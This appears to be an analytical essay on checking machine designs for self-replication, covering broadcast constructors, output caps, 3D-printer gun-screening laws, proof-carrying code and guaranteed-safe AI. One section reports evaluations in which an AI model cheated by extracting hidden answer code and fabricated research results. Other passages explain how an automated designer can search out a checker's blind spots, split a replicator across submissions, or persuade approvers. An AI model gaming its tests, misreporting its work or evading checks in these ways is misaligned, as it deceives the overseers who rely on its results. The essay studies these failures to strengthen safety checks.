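**Checking each pair.** The candidate design is now M together with one particular file, so the four tests can use the file's contents. If the file is a drawing of a bracket and nothing can change it before M reads it, the checker can usually clear the job. If 200 jobs arrive each day and the checker flags 1% of them, reviewing the flagged jobs at two hours each takes four hours a day.

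Suppose M has 400 parts, and a customer orders one spare of each, in 400 separate jobs. No single job contains a fabricator. The checker therefore has to count everything M has made as part of the surroundings, unless someone has scrapped it. It may then flag the 400th job, even if the customer only wants a spare gear. The checker also has to treat any new programmable machine M builds as a new fabricator, with its own inputs to control.

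The fabricator M might be restricted to 300 approved drawings. If the list of processes is also fixed, this is a closed parts library, which allows an exact check. But if a drawing is adjustable, even a short list can allow endlessly many parts. A bracket whose length the user can choose is probably harmless, while a "custom plate" whose outline the user can draw allows almost any flat part. The restriction also has to cover M's raw movement commands, because someone who can send those directly doesn't need a drawing.

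Each new fabricator might need a sealed controller that only a person can supply. The number of controllers then limits the number of fabricators, and this limit can be calculated using the weights from the production test.

This method works best for a machine with a narrow range. A fabricator that can build almost anything might build a chip-making machine and use it to make the controllers. Withholding a chemical element is more reliable, since no workshop process turns steel into iridium. The conditions that apply to the alloy cartridges also apply here.

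**Broadcasting instructions.** In Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture, a central computer sends instructions to many small constructors, which carry them out as they arrive, store no plans, and need very little equipment for interpreting instructions. Freitas and Merkle chose this arrangement for their proposed molecular assembler. They argue that it makes the constructors smaller, lets an operator switch them quickly to a new product, and is "inherently safe" because no constructor can work alone. They also quote NASA's 1980 study, which considered having workers on Earth control the lunar factory and send it the information it needed to replicate.

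A constructor stops building when it receives no signal. If the signal describes a constructor, every constructor in range builds another, and the new ones respond to the next broadcast. After ten rounds, one constructor has become 1,024. Under the definition of a replicator, copies count no matter who or what directs them, so the constructors replicate whenever an automatic transmitter keeps sending that description, even though the central computer is never copied. To prevent this, a person has to approve each broadcast. The approval should state how many machines it allows, because ten approvals that each said only "build one constructor" would let one constructor become 1,024.

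Freitas and Merkle compare the architecture to a cell, whose nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. The comparison also shows that the boundary has to include the source of the instructions, because a ribosome alone can't multiply, but a cell can, since it copies the nucleus as well. A constructor with a wide enough range could build a recorder and a transmitter, store the broadcast, and replay it after the operator has switched off the original transmitter. Encrypting the instructions wouldn't prevent a replay if the constructors still accepted old messages. Each message needs a number or a date that the constructors check, and the constructors must not be able to build others that skip the check.

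**Capping output.** If a fabricator can build other fabricators, it and all its descendants have to share one cap on output. If each had its own cap of ten machines, the third generation alone could contain 1,000, and the total would have no limit. They can share a cap by dividing a fixed supply of building grants.

Termination dates have a similar weakness. If each fabricator lasts 30 weeks and builds another every week, the population keeps growing even though each fabricator eventually stops. A shared calendar date ends the growth, but the population may be enormous by then.

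The Foresight Guidelines on nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, recommend termination dates, dependence on broadcasts and on artificial "vitamins" found in no natural environment, and control circuits arranged so that parts of a device don't work on their own. The guidelines mainly aim to stop replicators from multiplying outside a controlled setting, while allowing replication inside it. A site meant to have no replicators at all needs a stronger guarantee, so its environment model should include its own stockrooms and transmitters.

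### Screening files on 3D printers

Laws against 3D-printed guns may eventually provide a large trial of input screening. New York enacted a law in May 2026, and California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September. According to the bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), a printer with blocking technology may start a job only after an algorithm has examined the file and determined that it won't produce a firearm or a device that converts one into a machine gun. As worded there, the rule resembles a conservative check, because a file is blocked unless the algorithm clears it.

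Legislators did not expect the algorithm to be sound, though. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the June version called for acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives and prohibited any standard that required zero false negatives. It also required the algorithms to use a library of gun files commonly shared online and to detect modified versions of them.

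The signed law leaves out those passages and depends on a standard from the standards organisation ASTM International. By July 2027, California's Department of Justice must start checking whether ASTM has published a standard that shows the technology is feasible. If it has, the department has up to 24 months to issue its rules, and the restriction on sales starts a year after that. If no standard exists by July 2029, the department can stop checking, so the requirement may never take effect, as *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) points out. New York's requirement begins in 2029 at the earliest, and later if its experts decide that screening isn't yet feasible.

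The laws haven't yet produced any evidence of how well screening works. The Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026) quotes a manager at Physna, which sells shape-search software, who considers the technology ready to use. The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports both measures but expects them to fail, because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects stricter screening to block harmless pipes, and perhaps an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles a machine-gun part.

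*Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018) trained a small neural network on grey-scale images of 3D objects and reported 98.16% accuracy on its own dataset. If that 1.84% error rate applied equally to harmless files and gun files, the network would raise 18,400 false alarms per million harmless jobs and miss about one gun file in 54. Real performance could be much worse, since people who want to print guns can change their files until they pass.

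The objections to particular screening methods are more useful for a replication checker than the accuracy figure. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* notes that resizing an object or dividing it into separate parts may defeat a database of known designs. Dividing the object is the 400-spare-parts problem again, and better shape recognition doesn't solve it if the software examines each file separately. A database of known replicators would also be incomplete, because a fabricator with a wide range can build replicators that nobody has listed (step 7).

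Michael Weinberg, an expert on 3D printing policy, raises two further problems in 3D Printing Industry's *3D Printer Gun Screening Laws Tested by Technical and Enforcement Doubts*. A gun part can look like part of a door hinge, so software can't tell its purpose from its shape. Many printers also use open designs, so owners can replace the screening software. A replication checker can avoid the first problem by ignoring purpose. If a gear fits the fabricator, it could become part of another fabricator, whatever the customer wants it for. The drawback is that the checker has to count every spare gear. The second problem remains, and the site would need to prevent anyone, including the fabricator, from installing different control software.

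Supporters of the laws argue that imperfect screening would still discourage casual misuse. That is a fair argument for guns, since each additional gun takes another print job, but it is weaker for replicators because one missed file may be enough to produce many.

### Designs one part away

A fabricator without φ(M) needs only that file to replicate, and the factory module needs only controllers. Clearing these designs can be correct, but a small change in the site can turn them into replicators even if nobody changes the designs.

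The checker can measure how close a design is to being flagged. It adds one missing item at a time to the list of free inputs and repeats the tests. With 200 missing items, that takes 200 runs, and trying every pair takes another 19,900. If the module lacks only controllers, the checker flags it in one of the 200 runs. If the module also needs the special alloy and a person hands over each cartridge, no single addition produces a flag, but adding both controllers and alloy does.

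Freitas and Merkle would like replicator designs to be brittle, so that small changes reliably break them. They quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that engineers can achieve this. Evolution reaches a design through a long series of small changes, each of which has to work, so an evolved organism tends to have many close variants that also work. An engineer can go straight to a design that most small changes would break. By the same reasoning, designs from an evolutionary algorithm are likely to be less brittle.

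Designers can also make a machine brittle deliberately by adding a checksum, a short number calculated from its instructions. The machine recalculates the checksum before copying and halts if the result has changed. With a 32-bit checksum, a random change has about one chance in four billion of passing. But the checksum doesn't detect faults in the machine's body. Freitas and Merkle cite Chris Phoenix's example of a faulty robot arm that tends to build the same fault into new arms, even though the blueprint is unchanged.

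Their aim is to stop a replicator from evolving, and brittleness would help with that, but it doesn't remove near-replicators. If taking any one part out of a replicator stops it from copying itself, each of those incomplete versions is a harmless design one part away from replication. More generally, if engineers assemble a replicator one part at a time, one of those parts has to complete it. The design just before that step is not a replicator, and a sufficiently precise checker would clear it.

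The site can still keep a safety margin. For ordinary machines, each clearance should name the missing items it depends on, such as "valid only while a person approves every controller", so that the engineers know what to recheck when purchasing rules change. For fabricators that can make a wide range of things, the site could require at least two missing items, which have to be independent. If one update to the purchasing software would start automatic orders for both controllers and alloy, the module is still only one change away from replicating.

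## When the designer is optimising against the check

The factory module's designer is a program. It can submit thousands of designs a day, record which ones the checker clears, and adjust its later designs to match. This can cause trouble even if nobody intends to build a replicator. If the company rewards the designer for cheap pump housings, a module that builds more modules will make more housings than any harmless design, so a replicator that gets past the checker will probably score highest.

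### How search magnifies a small miss rate

Suppose the checker misses one replicator in 10,000, and the designer submits replicators chosen at random. The chance that the checker catches all of the first n is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. For n = 10,000 this is about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

| Replicators submitted | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
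| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

These numbers count only replicators, not all designs. If ten designs in a million were replicators, it would take a billion designs to get 10,000 replicators. But a designer that ranks its designs by expected output before submitting them will put replicators near the top.

The way the company chooses among cleared designs increases the risk. Suppose the designer submits a million designs, 10,000 of which are replicators, and the checker clears 900,000 harmless designs and perhaps one replicator. A cleared design picked at random would almost certainly be harmless, but the company builds the one with the highest output, so there is a 63% chance that it builds a replicator.

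Guided search can find a checker's mistake in far fewer tries than random search. Suppose the mistake affects only one combination of 14 yes-or-no design choices, out of 16,384. Trying the combinations in random order takes about 8,000 submissions on average. If the checker also returns a score that rises with each choice that matches the misjudged combination, the designer can change one choice at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and find the combination in at most 15 submissions. Real feedback is usually less helpful, but a learning designer can use even a bare "cleared" or "flagged" to guide its search.

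A check that is sound for its model flags every design that can replicate in that model, however many designs a search tries. Showing designers how a flagged design could copy itself does not weaken this guarantee, and they need that information to repair the design. However, a search can still find a design that cannot replicate in the model but can on the real site, and the checker will clear that design every time.

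*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) relates this problem to Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A proxy for harm may agree with people's judgement in ordinary cases but diverge from it when a strong optimiser targets the proxy. A model of the site that was accurate enough for human designers may therefore not be accurate enough for an automated designer.

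### Evidence from AI evaluations

AI systems do exploit the procedures that score them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

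The result depended mostly on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three cases. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The test suite also has few tasks at this level. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

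This evidence is about software tests, and METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card, as quoted by R&D World, that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

METR found the visible misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse things too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, if a design checker flags 1% of designs this month and 0.1% next month, the flag rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the designer has learned to make safer machines or has found something that the model of the site leaves out.

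People also search for weaknesses. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before release, and users got round its safety precautions within a day. In biology, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a study in Science, found that AI-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins could get past the screening of DNA orders. GlobalSpec reports that patched software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

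### Gaps between the model and the site

An optimiser can exploit an error in the model only if the error makes a replicator look harmless. Four sources of such errors need different remedies.

| Source of error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted part or service | Customers return old pumps, and the pumps contain usable controllers | Treat doubtful items as freely available, and compare the model with what actually arrives |
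| Wrong physical assumption | One module can't lift a sealed parts cabinet, but two together can | Assume the worst case that nobody can rule out, and test the assumption itself |
| Threshold | Orders under $100 need no approval | Limit the total over all orders |
| Replicator split across submissions | Three harmless machines can build all three kinds between them | Check each design together with everything already approved |

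The threshold for orders shows why a limit has to apply to a total. A module's parts cost $10,000, but if there are 400 of them, they average only $25 each. Lowering the threshold to $20 would require more approvals and still leave the cheaper parts uncontrolled. A daily limit on all orders would also fail because, like a monthly budget, it renews automatically, so the limit has to be a fixed total that only a person can renew.

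The model also includes the person who approves requests for controllers. Tegmark and Omohundro (*Provably safe systems*, 2023) warn that advanced AI systems could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who control dangerous equipment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possibilities and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. If the set includes "approves every request", controllers become freely available and the checker flags the module. The site can restore the module's clearance with a limit that no single approver can exceed, such as a locked store that holds 50 controllers and can't be refilled without a second signature from outside the site.

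Some errors will remain, so Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend watching a system in use for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear. They suggest approving a system for only a limited time. Suppose each clearance of a module lasts four weeks, and an unnoticed error lets the modules double every week. One module will have become 16 when the clearance ends, compared with about a billion after 30 weeks. The time limit works only if the site can stop the modules from outside, for instance by cutting their power, and if the engineers count the modules before renewing any clearance.

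### Replicators split across submissions

Suppose three designs arrive in different months for a site with free steel and scrap electronics. One is a press that makes frames from the steel, another is a bench that makes controllers from the scrap, and the third is an assembly cell that joins a frame and a controller into any of the three machines. Each machine consists of exactly those two parts. Nothing else on the site supplies frames or controllers, or assembles machines.

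| Machines on the site | What they can make |
|---|---|
| Press | Frames |
| Bench | Controllers |
| Assembly cell | Nothing |
| Press and bench | Frames and controllers, but no machines |
| Press and cell | Frames only |
| Bench and cell | Controllers only |
| All three | More of all three machines, without limit |

A checker clears all three designs whether it examines them separately or in pairs. Three companies unaware of each other could submit these designs honestly. An automated designer could also arrive at them by trial and error, since splitting a flagged machine into smaller ones is an ordinary way to get it approved.

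Security researchers call the software version of this problem k-ary codes, which split a malicious behaviour across k separate programs. Filiol (2007) formalised them in *Formalisation and implementation aspects of K-ary (malicious) codes*. Jacob and colleagues point out that older mathematical models of viruses only partly cover such codes, because they don't represent programs that interact.

Finding the parts that belong together is difficult. *Testing Detection of K-Ary Code Obfuscated by Metamorphic and Polymorphic Techniques* (2021) describes an attempt with a simulated keylogger, a program that records what someone types. The researchers divided it into disguised processes under a central controller, then searched for similarities between the processes. They assumed that the processes would have similar code for communicating with the controller, and had moderate success. A replication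 checker can't rely on similarity, because the press, the bench and the assembly cell don't resemble one another.

The checker needs only one run per submission, with the new design added to everything the site has approved and not scrapped. Checking every combination separately would take too long, because 200 approved designs form 19,900 pairs, about 1.3 million groups of three, and 2²⁰⁰ groups of any size. One run is enough because the checker's models drop every condition that requires something to be absent, so in those models adding a machine never makes another machine's process impossible. If all 200 machines together can't multiply, no smaller group of them can either.

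This remedy flags whichever design completes the loop, which may be the simplest of the three, and its designer may not know why. The checker should name the earlier approvals that the path uses, so that the engineers can consider withdrawing one of them instead. False positives also increase as the collection grows, because the model may combine machines that will never be near each other. The site can divide its collection into separate areas, but only if nothing carries parts, files or orders between them.

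### Designs that carry a proof

As the collection grows, finding a proof that a new design is harmless becomes more work. The site can leave that work to the designer. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, developed this arrangement for programs from sources that a computer's owner doesn't trust. An earlier paper, Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied it to programs that run inside an operating system's kernel. It has three stages:

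1. **Certification.** The owner publishes a safety policy, which says what a program may do and under what conditions. The program's author writes a proof that the program follows the policy and attaches it.
2. **Validation.** The owner's computer works out from the program itself which statement the proof has to establish, then checks that the attached proof does so.
3. **Execution.** The program runs as often as needed, without further checks.

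One of Necula's examples is a short, hand-optimised routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to read only permitted memory and to return a whole number. Since the list can have any length, the routine's author supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that one register holds a valid list and another holds a whole number. The proof shows that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass keeps it true, and that the result has the right type when the loop ends.

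The owner doesn't have to trust the author or know who it is. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, validation will usually fail. If it still succeeds, the altered program is safe too, because the proof is valid for the program that arrived.

A factory site can use the same three stages. Its policy lists the freely available inputs, the processes on the site, and the maximum number of modules. For a limit on growth, the certificate can be the weights from the production test. For the forecaster that might rent servers, it can be a list of rights. The checker confirms that the list includes every right the forecaster starts with, that no rule leads from rights on the list to a right outside it, and that "run a second forecaster" isn't on it. This list plays the same role as Necula's loop invariant.

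The checker must work out the processes and starting rights from the design and the site's records, just as Necula's validator uses the program to work out what must be proved. If the checker accepted the designer's summary instead, the designer could attach a correct proof about a simpler machine.

Certificates remove much of the advantage a designer gains from search, because a correct checker will reject every false certificate, even if the designer submits a million. Tegmark and Omohundro say an AI system may write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. Finding a proof is hard because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is quick. They cite a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath proof system that can check proofs in standard set theory, which is enough for nearly all of mathematics.

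The small size matters because a search will also find bugs in the checker, like those in the Linux proof checker that the *Keel* project replaced. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* explains that the user of a proof-carrying system has to trust both the statement of what "safe" means and the program that checks proofs and loads the code. The program it describes uses no software libraries and is small enough for a person to inspect in machine language. The paper cites a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a 300-line checker would have about a one-in-ten chance of containing a security bug, and a 30,000-line checker would contain about ten.

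A site that requires certificates will reject harmless designs whose designers can't find a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro are less worried by this because they argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated. Under the theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of the axioms, and they add that real computers have only finitely many states. Their argument is right in principle for one closed machine, although the proof might be far too long to write down. It doesn't extend to populations with inexhaustible supplies. For example, the module that replicates only if it finds an odd perfect number may be harmless even if no proof of that exists.

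### Can a proof cover a physical machine?

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees like these for AI systems in general. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that holds relative to the model. For the factory, these correspond to the model of the design and site, the rule against replicators, and the checker.

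They mainly argue that tests can find failures but can't show that none remain, especially when an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They compare the present state of AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using theory, but it leaves out the adversary. An optimised design may depend on exactly what the check leaves out, which isn't true of the wind on a bridge.

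Tegmark and Omohundro go further and propose hardware that will not run any program that lacks a valid proof. They would use it in drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories, and they mention "rogue system self-replication" among the things it would prevent. In their view, no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

Critics reply that a proof is about symbols, so when it is applied to a physical machine, any error in the model carries over. Necula's own safety theorem, for example, is about an idealised processor. NASA engineers used formal methods to check for design errors in a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but the result did not cover defective transistors or the landing itself.

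The critics also argue that a good model is hard to build and to match to the real world. A proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful would need a model of what any sequence could do in a human body, and a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the present state of whatever it describes. A buyer would also have to confirm that the machine they received is the one in the proof, with no added parts and no faults. AI systems that are good at finding proofs don't obviously help with any of this. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older version of the objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revised their theories.

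Revisions to physics are the least of these problems. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that present theories are accurate for the conditions in which machines operate, and a guarantee can require the machine to stay within those conditions. They concede that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Tegmark and Omohundro also list open problems in getting from model to machine, including bounding the errors in physical approximations and detecting hidden flaws in chips, such as a tiny added capacitor that slowly charges and then gives an attacker access.

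One reply to the critics is that a guarantee can allow for an imperfect model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1/10,000 per day, this bound is about 96% for a year and 37% for 10,000 days. But ε is hard to estimate. An error rate measured on ordinary designs is poor evidence about a design found by searching through a million candidates, because the search may have selected that design because the model is wrong about it.

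They also argue that any way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing down a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. They further argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because the system would need an accurate model only of the weakness it exploits, while the defender's model has to be right about every weakness.

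The most useful reply for a factory site is that engineers can choose machines that are easy to verify, as Tegmark and Omohundro recommend for hardware. A rule against replicators also requires much less of the model than a rule against harm, because the checker only has to show that something every copy needs will run out. If a clearance depends on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 18%, compared with 3% for three assumptions. The engineers can also pick assumptions that somebody can test. An inspector at the gate can measure whether a shipment contains iridium, for example, but not whether some program on the site will ever find a way to order a controller.
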